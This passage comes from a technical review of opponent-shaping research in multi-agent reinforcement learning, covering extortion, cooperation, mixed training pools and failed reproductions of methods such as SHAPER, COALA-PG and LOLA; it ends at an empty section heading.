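Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extended Press and Dyson's theory of extortion to groups. In a group, an extortion factor of χ means that the extorters' average gain over mutual defection is χ times the average gain of everyone else. One of their examples is a public goods game, in which players pay into a pot that is multiplied and shared equally. Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is a game of this kind, with a contribution of 3 and a multiplier of 2n/3. Putting these values into Hilbe and colleagues'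 formula gives the largest factor that allied extorters can enforce against m outsiders:

χ_max = m / (m − 1.5), for m of 2 or more

There is no upper limit on the extortion factor against a single outsider, as in the two-player game. A lone extorter can enforce a factor of at most 4 with three players, 2 with four and 1.6 with five. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* also reports that a single player has less control as the number of players grows.

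These limits apply to fixed memory-one strategies in an infinitely repeated game. SHAPER can change its behavior as the learners adapt, and in the two-player prisoner's dilemma it earned more than any fixed extortioner could. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the outsiders will cooperate as a shaper needs them to. As a group, they do best against extortion by cooperating, but an individual outsider may still prefer to leave the cooperating to the others.

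### More shapers in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift

Additional shapers give each learner more reason to cooperate. If k of the n players are shapers and all of them play proportional tit-for-tat, they respond to one another as well as to the learners, so one cooperative move sets off a series of others. Ignoring discounting, the learner that made the first move eventually gets back 2k/(n − k) points. This exceeds the 1 point it lost by cooperating only when shapers make up more than a third of the group.

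In Souly and colleagues' experiments, welfare in the prisoner's dilemma was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. This match with the calculation may be partly luck, because a third of three to five players is only one or two agents, and the paper does not describe the strategies the shapers learned.

Welfare fell once shapers were in the majority, which Souly and colleagues attribute to excessive exploitation of the remaining learners. The five-player payoffs show what this does to the group in the extreme case where every shaper defects and every learner cooperates:

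| Shapers | Each shaper's payoff | Each learner's payoff | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 26 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

Full cooperation gives each player 8 points, and universal defection gives each 1. With one exploiter, the learners still score far more than 1, but with four, the remaining learner scores less than 1. This is consistent with the theory of alliances, in which the limit on extortion in a five-player group rises from 1.6 for one extorter to 2 for two and 4 for three, and disappears for four.

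Exploiting the learner this heavily also leaves the shapers worse off than cooperating would. Four shapers that always cooperated would earn 6 points each even if the learner always defected, twice what they get by exploiting it. Training on a shared score should have pushed them towards cooperation, so the fall in welfare is more consistent with training each shaper on its own reward, unless the search failed to find the better strategy. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues with random memory-one co-players, extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over outsiders, but sufficiently large generous alliances earned the most for their own members.

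In Snowdrift, welfare rose with the number of shapers. Only one player has to shovel and the total work is fixed, so the group's total payoff is the same whoever does it. The group does worse when everyone waits for someone else. When several shapers refuse to shovel, fewer learners are left to wait for each other, and a learner left alone with the shapers does best by clearing the road. This raises the group's welfare but leaves that learner with all the work. Souly and colleagues describe the shapers as helping to settle which learner gets exploited.

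### When a majority must cooperate

More shapers did not generally raise welfare in the Tragedy of the Commons or Stag Hunt. The only success was with three players, when one of two shapers cooperated and the other defected. Coordination failed with more players or more shapers.

The payoffs in the Tragedy of the Commons suggest why. Contributing always takes 3 points from a player, and it adds 5 only if it tips the group over the threshold. A player who thinks about one round at a time should therefore contribute only if the chance of being decisive is above 60%.

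In a game with three players, two of whom must contribute, a learner's contribution matters only when exactly one of the other two contributes. If they each contribute half the time, this happens in half of all rounds. Contributing then changes the learner's expected payoff by 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5, so it learns to stop. If instead one shaper always contributes and the other never does, the learner's choice decides the outcome of every round, and it earns 2 by contributing and 0 by refusing. The contributing shaper also earns 2, and the free-riding one earns 5. Souly and colleagues observed this division of roles. The contributing shaper would earn more as the free rider, but if it stopped contributing too, all three would get nothing.

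The same arrangement fails with five players. One contributing shaper and one free-riding shaper leave three learners to provide two contributions. A learner's contribution changes the outcome only when exactly one of the other two learners contributes, which happens at most half the time if those two choose independently and with the same probability. All three learners therefore tend to stop contributing, and the contributing shaper loses 3 points a round.

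If both shapers contributed, the group would need only one learner to join them. But a shaper that starts contributing while everyone else defects loses 3 points, and the group gains nothing until two more players contribute. Two contributors out of five therefore leave the group worse off than none, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma every additional cooperator helps the group even if nobody follows.

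Adding shapers also creates disagreement about who should contribute. With three shapers and two learners, at least one shaper must contribute even if both learners do. When both learners contribute, a shaper earns 5 points if it leaves the contribution to another shaper and 2 if it contributes itself. If none of the shapers contributes, each gets 0 and the two learners lose 3 points each. Shapers that have all learned to make others cooperate are poorly prepared to settle this among themselves.

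Souly and colleagues took the failures as a sign that the whole shaping approach is limited. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested several shapers of only one design, trained with one optimiser and a fairly small population. Changing several shapers' behavior at once might well require a search with more than 100 candidates per generation. They did not vary the population size or include simpler shapers in the training groups, a change that Meulemans and colleagues later found important in two-player games.

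### Later work with larger groups

Nobody appears to have re-run these experiments with meta-learned shapers. Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament matched agents only in pairs, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) also used a two-player prisoner's dilemma. The evidence from larger groups comes from a different kind of shaper, which has been much more successful.

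*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that adds one term to an ordinary learning update. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. The term multiplies the agent's own past advantages by its co-player's current advantage. The agent therefore favors actions that benefit the co-player after things have gone well for the agent, and actions that harm the co-player after things have gone badly. The method needs neither meta-episodes nor a predicted learning step, although Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update contains a similar product.

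Advantage Alignment was tested in Commons Harvest, where seven players eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the tested agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 per copy, while no other method averaged more than 0.94. These scores are for the best of ten trained agents, so they are better evidence of what the method can achieve than of how it usually performs. Still, the five shapers, a majority of the players, protected the apples despite the two exploiters.

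*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) also applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy, in which companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and investors decide which companies to fund. The researchers made this spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise private and collective incentives barely conflicted. They then increased the number of agents while keeping the total starting capital fixed. PPO agents that maximised everyone's combined reward failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. Advantage Alignment kept welfare high with up to ten agents.

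They attribute part of this success to an early bias towards cooperation. Early in training, an agent's results improve faster than its expectations, so its past advantages tend to be positive and the extra term rewards it for helping others. The bias fades as the expectations catch up, but by then the agents may have escaped the defection in which other learners get stuck. SHAPER has no such bias, and in the majority games it has to search for cooperation even though the first steps lower its score.

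These results weaken the case that shaping in general must fail in large groups, but they do not refute Souly and colleagues' finding about SHAPER. In the simulated economy, all the companies shared one set of parameters and all the investors shared another, and in Commons Harvest the five shapers were copies of one agent. Neither experiment mixed shapers from separate training runs, whose policies might conflict over who should contribute.

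## COALA-PG: cooperation in mixed pools, defection among shapers alone

M-FOS pairs learned to cooperate when their early partners were naive learners, and adding more shapers to a larger group sometimes lowered everyone's payoff. Both results suggest that the mix of agents in training matters as much as the design of the shaper. Meulemans and colleagues studied this in the prisoner's dilemma, where they could calculate every gradient exactly, and concluded that shapers learn to cooperate with each other because they also train against naive learners, which they exploit. They then developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), a training method that produced the same result in neural networks that learn from sampled play. Their exact calculations fit well with earlier findings, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the neural-network result in 2026.

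### The two gradients

The calculations use payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, with mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection worth 0. Every agent has a memory-one policy. A shaper plays a single policy φ for the whole meta-episode, like the Good Shepherd, so it can't alternate between extortion and outright defection as M-FOS can.

Against a naive learner, the shaper maximises its total return while the learner updates M times:

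J̄(φ) = Σₘ J(φ, ψₘ), where ψₘ₊₁ = ψₘ + η ∇J′(φ, ψₘ)

Here J is the shaper's return from one inner episode, J′ is the learner's return, ψₘ is the learner's policy after m updates and η is the learner's step size. Differentiating J̄ gives the shaping gradient, which includes the effect of φ on each of the learner's updates.

Another shaper, with policy φ′, does not change during the meta-episode. All the inner episodes are then alike, and the shaper follows the plain gradient ∂J(φ, φ′)/∂φ. In a mixed pool where naive learners make up a share p of the partners, each shaper follows a weighted average of the two:

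g = p · dJ̄/dφ + (1 − p) · ∂J(φ, φ′)/∂φ

The second term is the gradient that a naive learner would follow. In this model, shapers therefore respond to each other exactly as naive learners do, and they learn shaping only from the first term.

### From extortion to cooperation

Shapers trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even when the shapers started out defecting in every round. A numerical check shows that they can escape constant defection by changing one of the policy's five probabilities, the probability of cooperating after a round in which the shaper defected and the learner cooperated. With probabilities constrained to be at least zero, the shaping gradient at constant defection is zero for the other four.

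This makes sense because a constant defector never reaches the two states in which it has just cooperated. If it cooperated on the first move or after mutual defection, it would lose a point without rewarding any cooperation by the learner. But even a small chance of returning the learner's cooperation slows the learner's shift towards defection, and each extra cooperative move by the learner gives the shaper 2 points. The shaper therefore starts rewarding cooperation. The more it does so, the more the learner cooperates, until the shaper is returning just enough cooperation to keep the learner cooperating.

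Next, Meulemans and colleagues let two of these extorters train against each other. Two fixed extorters would both end up with the mutual-defection payoff, but these two could still change their policies. Against an extorter with χ = 3, for example, a player that cooperates gives up 1 point and gets back 10/7 on average, so the plain gradient, which leads to defection against a partner that always defects, leads to cooperation here. As each player returned more favors, the other had more reason to cooperate, and both ended up cooperating.

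However, the plain gradient does not train a player to keep punishing defection. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) studies a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player can predict the other's move and react to it, so reacting to a predicted move takes the place of remembering a past one. Naive learners started close to a reciprocal policy, with about a 95% chance of cooperating after predicting cooperation and a 5% chance after predicting defection. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to break down after a few hundred learning steps. Against a partner that nearly always reciprocates, a player does better by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids occasional retaliation. Once one player does so, the other no longer has a reason to reciprocate. Pairs of LOLA agents with the same starting policy kept cooperating for all 1,000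 steps.

A mixed pool can prevent this decay because naive learners are always present. A shaper that stopped punishing defection would lose its influence over them, so the shaping gradient keeps restoring reciprocity, while the plain gradient leads reciprocating agents to cooperate. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, shapers trained in a mixed pool cooperated with each other even when they started with a cooperation probability of about 1%, although this took longer. The agents quickly learned to reward naive learners, but the shaping gradient did not push them to cooperate on the first move. They began to do so only once their partners rewarded cooperation enough to make opening with it worthwhile, and cooperation then rose sharply.

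Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium of the mixed pool either. Shapers that started from it moved away, because a slightly different policy shaped naive learners faster. The new policies still cooperated fully with each other.

### Why shapers alone keep defecting

Without naive learners, p is zero and only the plain gradient remains. Each shaper's partner defects nearly all the time and hardly reacts to anything, so cooperating loses a point and gains almost nothing in return. Shapers trained only with each other stayed in mutual defection.

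| Training partners | Effect of the shaping gradient | Effect of the plain gradient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learners only | Towards extortion | None | Extortion |
| Shapers only | None | Towards defection | Mutual defection |
| Naive learners, then shapers | Towards extortion at first | Towards cooperation afterwards | Mutual cooperation |
| Both throughout | Towards extortion | Towards cooperation once partners reciprocate | Mutual cooperation |

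The experiments used 32 random seeds. The charts show only the middle half of the results, so a minority of runs could have ended differently.

Defection among shapers alone follows almost directly from how the model works. With p at zero, the two "shapers" are naive learners with a different optimiser, and Foerster and colleagues had already found that naive learners defect. Defection would be more surprising in agents with a memory, which could in principle respond to each other during a meta-episode. Meulemans and colleagues also found it when they trained such agents without naive learners, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, from much of the same team, reports it in a version with no separate naive learners.

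This also explains why the M-FOS training schedule works. Both agents learn to reward cooperation in the early phase against naive learners, so by the time they mostly play each other, the plain gradient leads towards cooperation.

Unlike a mixed pool, the schedule eventually removes the naive learners, and with them the pressure to keep punishing. The M-FOS pairs in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated to the end of training, including more than 350 updates of pure self-play. So cooperation doesn't always break down quickly, but these runs don't show how long it would last. In the Coin Game, each agent met only about 100 naive learners in training. If that was too few to learn extortion, then under this account we would expect the unreliable cooperation that Lee and colleagues found there.

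### LOLA with short and long look-aheads

LOLA has no naive learners in its training pool, yet two LOLA agents usually cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues explained this by varying how far ahead LOLA looks. The original method could predict only one learning step, but *DiCE* (2018) introduced a way to differentiate through any number of them. With M look-ahead steps, a LOLA agent follows the gradient

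d/dφ J(φ, φ′ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)

where φ′ is the co-player's current policy and each Δ is a predicted naive step. In effect, LOLA imagines a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy, and this starting point is the key to the explanation.

After one or two steps, the imagined learner still plays much like the real co-player. The derivative then includes both parts of the mixed-pool gradient, which together lead to cooperation. One part measures how φ influences the predicted steps, and the other measures how well φ performs against an opponent similar to the other LOLA agent.

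After 20 steps, the imagined learner has moved far from the real co-player and mostly complies with LOLA. LOLA's gradient then points toward exploiting a compliant learner and contains almost no information about the real co-player. Pairs of LOLA agents trained with long look-aheads earned low payoffs across 64 random seeds.

The two LOLA agents received low payoffs because each was trying to extort the other, not because both had learned to defect. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers froze a LOLA policy trained with 20 look-aheads and trained a new naive learner against it from a random start. The LOLA policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation, which constant defection could not have done.

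In a further test, Meulemans and colleagues added the missing plain gradient to LOLA's update, which improved the scores with long look-aheads. The amount needed fits the explanation:

| Look-ahead steps | Weight on LOLA's gradient | Weight on the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 40% | 60% |

*COLA* describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. Earlier researchers suspected that this well-known flaw came from LOLA's mistaken assumption that its co-player is naive, but these results show that the assumption does little harm as long as LOLA's prediction stays close to the real co-player's behavior. LOLA makes the same assumption with one look-ahead step as with 20, and only the long look-ahead leads to mutual extortion.

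Hutter had found a similar pattern some years earlier by changing the size of the co-player's assumed step instead of the number of steps. He pointed out that assuming a step much larger than the real one is like looking several steps ahead. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA pairs with a very small assumed step behaved like naive learners and defected. They cooperated most when the assumed step was about three times the real one. Their normalised payoff averaged 0.99 at that size and 0.69 when the assumed step was 30 times the real one.

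The decline was milder than the one Meulemans and colleagues saw, since mutual cooperation was still the most common outcome. Hutter did not test whether the agents had become extorters, but he calculated a clear case of arrogance in the tandem game, where each player gains by raising its own number but both lose if the total gets too high. Two LOLA players each raise their number, expecting the other to back down. Their combined payoff falls as the step they assume gets larger.

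### Learning from a batch of games

The exact calculations require access to the co-player's policy and learning rule. COALA-PG needs neither, because it estimates the shaping gradient from play alone. Its main innovation is in how it deals with batched updates, which earlier methods handled badly. A naive learner usually plays B games at once, for example 16, and averages what it learns from them.

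This affects how much credit a shaper's action deserves. An action has its full immediate effect on one game. Its effect on the learner's update is only about 1/B as large as it would be if the shaper had acted the same way in every game, but the updated learner then plays in all B games. COALA-PG accounts for both facts:

∇J̄ = E Σ_b Σ_l ∇log π(a_bl | h_bl) · [ (1/B) N_bl + (1/B) Σ_c F_cl ]

The sums run over the B games and the shaper's moves in each. The factor ∇log π(a_bl | h_bl) points in the direction that makes move l in game b more likely, given everything the shaper has observed in that game. N_bl is the reward still to come from game b in the current inner episode, and F_cl is the reward from game c in all later inner episodes. The formula divides the current-episode return by B and averages later returns over the whole batch. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the formula equals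 the true gradient of the shaper's expected return per game.

They compared COALA-PG with two other rules. One is the M-FOS rule, which they reconstructed from the public code because the M-FOS paper does not explain how the rule handles batches. The other, a batch-unaware rule, treats each game as if the learner learned from that game alone.

| Rule | Current-episode return | Later returns | Terms for the B games |
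|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | This game's, divided by B | Average over all B games | Added |
| M-FOS | This game's, in full | Average over all B games | Added |
| Batch-unaware | This game's, in full | This game's only | Averaged |

A made-up example shows why the factor 1/B matters. Suppose cooperating in a game loses the shaper 1 point now. Cooperating in all 16 games would make the learner more cooperative and later gain the shaper 3 points per game, so cooperation is worthwhile. A single cooperative move has a sixteenth of that effect, so it raises later returns by 3/16 of a point per game. COALA-PG compares this gain with a loss of 1/16 and encourages the move, whereas M-FOS compares it with a loss of 1 and discourages it.

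M-FOS thus gives the current episode B times too much weight. One passage in Meulemans and colleagues' results instead describes the error as a disproportionate weight on future returns. Their equations contradict this, and so do the measurements in their appendix, which show that under the M-FOS rule the gradient from future episodes becomes very small compared with that from the current one.

The batch-unaware rule makes much the same mistake. In any one game, the learner's later play improves by 3/16 of a point, which the rule also compares with the full loss of 1 point. Averaging the terms instead of adding them only makes the whole gradient smaller, which a larger step size can offset. This would explain why the two rules performed identically against naive learners.

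The error may also help explain earlier results. M-FOS used its own rule in the Coin Game, where the learner updated from 512 games at once, so the current episode would have had far too much weight. In Lee and colleagues' re-run of that experiment, M-FOS scored very well by taking the learner's coins but did not raise the pair's combined score, as one would expect from an agent that mostly pursued immediate reward. The matrix-game results for M-FOS are unaffected because Lu and colleagues calculated those returns exactly, without batches. SHAPER also avoids the problem because evolution strategies do not assign credit to single actions.

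COALA-PG needs the correction only against naive learners. When two shapers meet, neither updates between inner episodes, so the parallel games are independent and the batch-unaware rule is correct. The training program therefore has to track which kind of partner each game involved. The agent does not receive this label and has to infer from its partner's play whether it is facing a learner or another shaper.

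### Sequence models in the prisoner's dilemma

For the neural-network experiments, Meulemans and colleagues used Hawk, a recurrent network that can process long histories efficiently. The shaper's memory covered the whole meta-episode of 20 inner episodes, each 10 rounds long. The naive learners used the same kind of network, but their memory covered only the current inner episode, and they updated after each batch of 16 games.

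When trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned far more than agents trained with the M-FOS or batch-unaware rule. They kept the learner's defection rate low early in the meta-episode and exploited its cooperation towards the end, when the learner had little time left to react. M-FOS agents defected from the start. We would expect this from the misweighting, since defecting always gives the higher payoff in the current round and the reward for teaching the learner comes later.

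Four shapers then trained in a mixed pool in which 75% of each shaper's partners were naive learners. The COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and still extorted the naive learners. Agents with the same network but trained with the M-FOS or batch-unaware rule ended up defecting, as did COALA-PG agents trained without naive learners.

The comparison between the rules was reasonably fair. The same search for good settings was run for every method and gave identical values for all of them, and the final results came from five new random seeds. The "M-FOS" agent in this experiment combined the M-FOS rule with the Hawk network instead of using the original two-part design, because Khan and colleagues had shown that a single network with a full memory works better. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of the M-FOS learning rule, but it does not contradict the cooperation that pairs of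 original M-FOS agents reached in the same game.

The published results also don't establish how many naive learners a pool needs for shapers to cooperate. They cover pools with 100%, 75% and 0% naive partners, and a pool made up mostly of shapers might behave like either of the last two.

### CleanUp-lite

Cooperating takes a single action in the prisoner's dilemma, but a series of actions in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of the game CleanUp. The players move around a small grid with an orchard and a river. Each apple a player picks is worth 1 point, but apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and none grow while there are three or more patches of dirt. The game starts with three patches, so somebody has to clean before any apples grow. Cleaning itself earns no points, so each player would rather leave it to the other. A player can also zap a nearby opponent, which usually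 freezes the opponent for five steps.

Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the other rules. They taught the learner to zap less often and to do more of the cleaning than they did. The river was cleaner and more apples grew, so the learner also earned more than it did with the other shapers. This resembles SHAPER's gridworld results, where the learner also benefited from being shaped. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the shaper's gains came largely at the learner's expense. One likely reason for the difference is that a shaper in CleanUp-lite has more to gain from making the pair productive, because more apples then grow for it to collect.

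In a mixed pool, COALA-PG agents did better with each other than agents trained with the other rules did. They shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less as training went on. They also zapped less than in games between COALA-PG agents and naive learners, which suggests that each shaper had discouraged the other from zapping.

The mixed pool worked somewhat differently in CleanUp-lite. A naive learner would take too long to learn the game from scratch, so the researchers started each one as a copy of a current shaper and let it learn for only five inner episodes. This makes the training more like LOLA's, which also uses a naive learner that starts from a shaper's current policy and has little time to move away from it. Meulemans and colleagues proved that COALA-PG estimates nearly the same gradient as LOLA when the naive learners start from the co-players' policies and the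 shaper keeps no memory between inner episodes.

They did not report a pool of only shapers in CleanUp-lite, so the finding that shapers cooperate only when the pool includes naive learners comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone. The CleanUp-lite results mainly show that COALA-PG works in a harder game.

### COALA-PG meets M-FOS

Meulemans and colleagues also trained a COALA-PG agent with an M-FOS agent in the prisoner's dilemma, while both also played naive learners. Each cooperated in about 85% of rounds (0.850 for COALA-PG and 0.853 for M-FOS). M-FOS agents trained with each other and naive learners had defected against each other, so replacing one of them with a COALA-PG agent was enough to make both cooperate.

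The error in M-FOS's gradient affects what it learns from naive learners, so two M-FOS agents never become good enough at extortion to give each other a reason to cooperate. COALA-PG does learn to reward cooperation, so an M-FOS agent paired with it learns to cooperate just by following its plain gradient against a partner that reciprocates.

COALA-PG and M-FOS scored practically the same, although COALA-PG might have been expected to exploit M-FOS, the weaker shaper. M-FOS learned between meta-episodes, where COALA-PG could not observe the changes or account for them. The two had also trained together throughout, so the scores show where joint learning settled, but not how a fully trained COALA-PG agent would treat an M-FOS agent it had never met.

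Meulemans and colleagues chose not to pair COALA-PG with LOLA because they considered the match unfair. LOLA learns during the meta-episode, as a naive learner does, so COALA-PG would meet new LOLA agents thousands of times in training, while LOLA would never observe COALA-PG learning. They predicted that COALA-PG would extort LOLA, but earlier results make this less certain. M-FOS had the same advantage over LOLA, yet cooperated with it when trained with PPO, which they also used for COALA-PG in this game.

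### The failed reproduction

Meulemans and colleagues had released no code, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG from the paper's description. They set a pass mark for each experiment before running it.

The reconstruction passed the test against naive learners with returns of 1.376 and 1.401, where the pass mark was 0.40. These appear to be averages per round. If so, the shaper earned well above the mutual-cooperation payoff of 1 and was clearly exploiting its co-player.

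The mixed pool failed just as clearly. Lee and colleagues required a "recovery" of at least 0.5 and measured 0.035. In their SHAPER check, "recovery" meant the share of a known effect that a re-run reproduces. If it means the same here, the shapers hardly cooperated at all.

The reconstruction may be at fault. Although it passed the first test, its mixed-pool code could still be wrong, because a mixed pool also involves training four shapers at once, using a different gradient for each kind of partner and balancing what the agents learn from the two. Small details could matter here. For instance, Meulemans and colleagues mention that centring the reward estimates separately for naive and shaping partners helped in mixed pools, although their listed settings for the prisoner's dilemma turn this option off.

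The reconstruction also seems to have differed from the original, because it learned faster than the published curve. Lee and colleagues matched the original pace only by taking one optimiser step per iteration, instead of the equivalent of eight listed in the paper. They then tried the mixed pool again with the paper's number of steps and it still failed, so learning speed alone is unlikely to explain the failure.

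The other possibility is that cooperation in mixed pools of neural networks is fragile. The published result comes from five seeds run by one research group, after a search for settings that worked well. If the method produces cooperation only under particular settings, it would still support the theory but be much less useful for building agents that cooperate reliably. Determining which explanation is right would require the original code or a second independent attempt to reproduce the result.

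The failure does not affect the exact calculations, which use five-parameter policies and no sampled play. The central claim from these calculations is that two shapers can cooperate after learning to exploit naive learners, and two other groups reproduced this cooperation between M-FOS agents trained on such a schedule. The evidence for keeping naive learners in the pool throughout is weaker with neural networks.

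Because of the failed check, Lee and colleagues entered COALA-PG in their tournament only as an agent trained against naive learners, so the tournament didn't test the mixed-pool training that was supposed to make it cooperate.

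## Agents that adapt within an episode

In the experiments with M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG, the naive learners and the shapers were different agents. In February 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google described a simpler arrangement in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents have enough memory to adapt to a partner within a single episode, and the same agents learn to influence how their partners adapt. They learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without a shaping rule or any naive learners in the training pool.

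### A pool of learners and random policies

The payoffs are again 2, 1, 0 and −1. An episode lasts 100 rounds, and there are no meta-episodes. Each learning agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one policy. The random policy never learns, and its five probabilities come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

The learning agents are recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, and their memory covers the whole episode. They get no label for their partner's type, so they have to infer it from the partner's moves. Adapting this way, through memory and without changing the network's weights, is called in-context learning.

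Few random policies reward cooperation enough to make it worthwhile. Against a simplified partner that reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating is worthwhile with these payoffs only if the partner is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. If both probabilities are drawn at random, that happens one time in eight. To do well, an agent has to test each partner, cooperate with the few that reward cooperation and defect against the rest.

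### The same agent as shaper and learner

An in-context learner can be extorted because it treats an extorter like any other partner that rewards cooperation. A naive learner needs many inner episodes to settle on full cooperation with an extorter, whereas an in-context learner can do so within one episode, with its weights frozen.

The agent learns shaping more slowly, through training that adjusts its weights to raise its total reward over the 100 rounds. If a move makes the partner more cooperative later in the episode, that total goes up, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes the move more likely. This also avoids the credit problem that COALA-PG was built to correct, because the partner adapts in each game using only what happened in that game.

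Every learning agent therefore adapts during episodes and learns between them how to shape others. The random policies are there to give the agents a reason to keep adapting. Unlike the naive learners in earlier pools, they never change, so the agents cannot shape them.

### The two training methods

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two quite different methods. One, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard algorithm that estimates future reward and makes a move more likely if it turns out better than the estimate. It treats the partner as part of the environment and has no term for shaping.

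Their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict everything in the game, including the agent's own moves. To choose a move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds with this network and estimates the total reward Q that would follow each option. It then plays according to

π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) · exp(β Q(x, a))

where x is the history so far, p(a | x) is the network's prediction of the agent's own move, and β sets how strongly expected reward changes that prediction. The researchers first trained the network on 200,000 games between random policies. In each of 30 phases, the agents then played 20,000 new games, and a freshly initialised network learned from all the games collected so far. The improved play from one phase thus shaped the predictions used in the next.

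The published value of β, 0.01, is hard to reconcile with the results. At this value, each extra point the agent expects from a move raises the odds of choosing it by only about 1%. Defecting against an unconditional cooperator gains exactly 1 point, so over 30 phases the direct effect would raise the odds of defecting by about a third. Anyone repeating the experiment should check whether the original code rescales the rewards, or whether 0.01 is the inverse of β.

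### Cooperation in the mixed pool and defection without it

Agents trained with either method converged to cooperation with each other. Weis and colleagues plotted the results over ten random seeds but did not give the final cooperation rates as numbers. They also examined play within an episode partway through training, when the agents began by trying to extort each other and cooperated more as the episode went on. When an agent identified its partner as a random policy that did not resemble tit-for-tat, it mostly defected.

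The researchers then changed the training in two ways, again with ten seeds each:

| Training | Partner's identity | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learners and random policies | Hidden | Mutual cooperation |
| Learners and random policies | Revealed | Mutual defection |
| Learners only | Not needed | Mutual defection |

The result for learners alone matches what Meulemans and colleagues found with COALA-PG. The result is clearest for A2C, where the only reported change was removing the random policies. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the initial training games with random sequences of moves, in which neither player reacts to the other. A network trained on such games starts out predicting that the other player will not reciprocate cooperation, which alone could push the agents towards defection.

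Weis and colleagues searched for good A2C settings in each experiment but listed them only for the main tests. If the two ablations reused settings chosen for the mixed pool, that could have made cooperation harder to reach.

### Why revealing the partner's identity leads to defection

The agents in the identity test received a description of their partner before the first move. If the partner was a random policy, the description listed the exact probability of each move in every situation. If the partner was another learning agent, the description was a string of zeros, so the agent could tell that its partner was a learner but not how it would play.

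With this label, an agent can learn to play differently against each kind of partner. It can work out the best reply to a random policy from the description alone, so it has little need to test its partner and adapt to the results. In games labelled with zeros, its partner is another learner that does not already reward cooperation. Defecting therefore earns more from the start, and both agents learn to defect. What they learned against random policies does not have to carry over to these games.

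Hiding the label forces the agent to use one adaptive policy with everyone. It cannot stop responding to learners without also doing worse against random policies, and this responsiveness lets other learners shape it.

The explanation for cooperation in COALA-PG's mixed pools depends on the same condition, although Meulemans and colleagues did not test it. In their exact calculations, a shaper plays the same policy against naive learners and other shapers. If it could tell them apart in advance, it could extort the naive learners and still defect against every shaper.

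Knowing about a partner does not have to destroy cooperation, however. The experiment tested only a label that identified the partner as a learner. A label showing how strongly the other learner reciprocated might have helped, because each agent would then have had a reason to reciprocate more.

### From best replies to extortion and cooperation

Weis and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism one step at a time. They first trained an agent only against random policies, then tested it against various fixed strategies. It found the best reply to each within an episode. Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it to see whether the new agent would learn extortion. Finally, they trained two agents that had learned to exploit the frozen agent against each other.

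| Test | PPI (10 seeds) | A2C (5 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Training against random policies | Learned best replies | Learned best replies |
| Exploiter's score against the frozen adapter | About 0.9 | About 1.25 |
| Two exploiters trained together | Became cooperative | Moved towards cooperation, but some runs could return to defection |

The scores appear to be averages per round. If so, the A2C exploiter clearly beat the mutual-cooperation payoff of 1, and the payoffs imply that its partner earned at most 0.5. The A2C exploiter's score is close to the 1.29 that a fixed extorter with χ = 3 would get from a full cooperator. The PPI exploiter took the larger share of the reward by extorting the adapter. It earned more than it would have under mutual defection, but slightly less than under mutual cooperation.

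To explain the gap, Weis and colleagues suggest that the PPI adapter may have been harder to exploit or that A2C may have found a better exploiter. Pairing each exploiter with the other method's adapter would help distinguish these explanations. PPI's short planning horizon may also have contributed, since it ignores rewards more than 15 rounds away.

The A2C exploiter's higher score may not be better evidence of extortion. Its behavior over the episode was irregular, so the researchers suspected a complex strategy aimed at weaknesses in that particular adapter. PPI's exploiter behaved more like a standard extorter. The difference matters for the last test because extortion makes cooperation the other player's best reply, whereas a strategy that exploits one frozen network may give a new partner no reason to cooperate.

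When the PPI exploiters trained together, cooperation increased within episodes and over training. Two extorters with fixed memory-one policies would have drifted towards mutual defection during an episode, so the increase within episodes suggests that these agents were still adapting to each other.

The A2C pairs were less stable, which Weis and colleagues attribute to problems in training. Another possibility is that the agents gradually stopped punishing defection, as Hutter's naive learners did. The two exploiters no longer met random policies, so they had less incentive to keep testing how their partner responded. In the full mixed pool, where random policies made up half the partners, A2C agents converged to cooperation.

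These tests show that each step can happen, at least with PPI. The main evidence that the steps occur together in the mixed pool is the snapshots from partway through training, in which early attempts at extortion gave way to cooperation.

### Reputation as an alternative explanation

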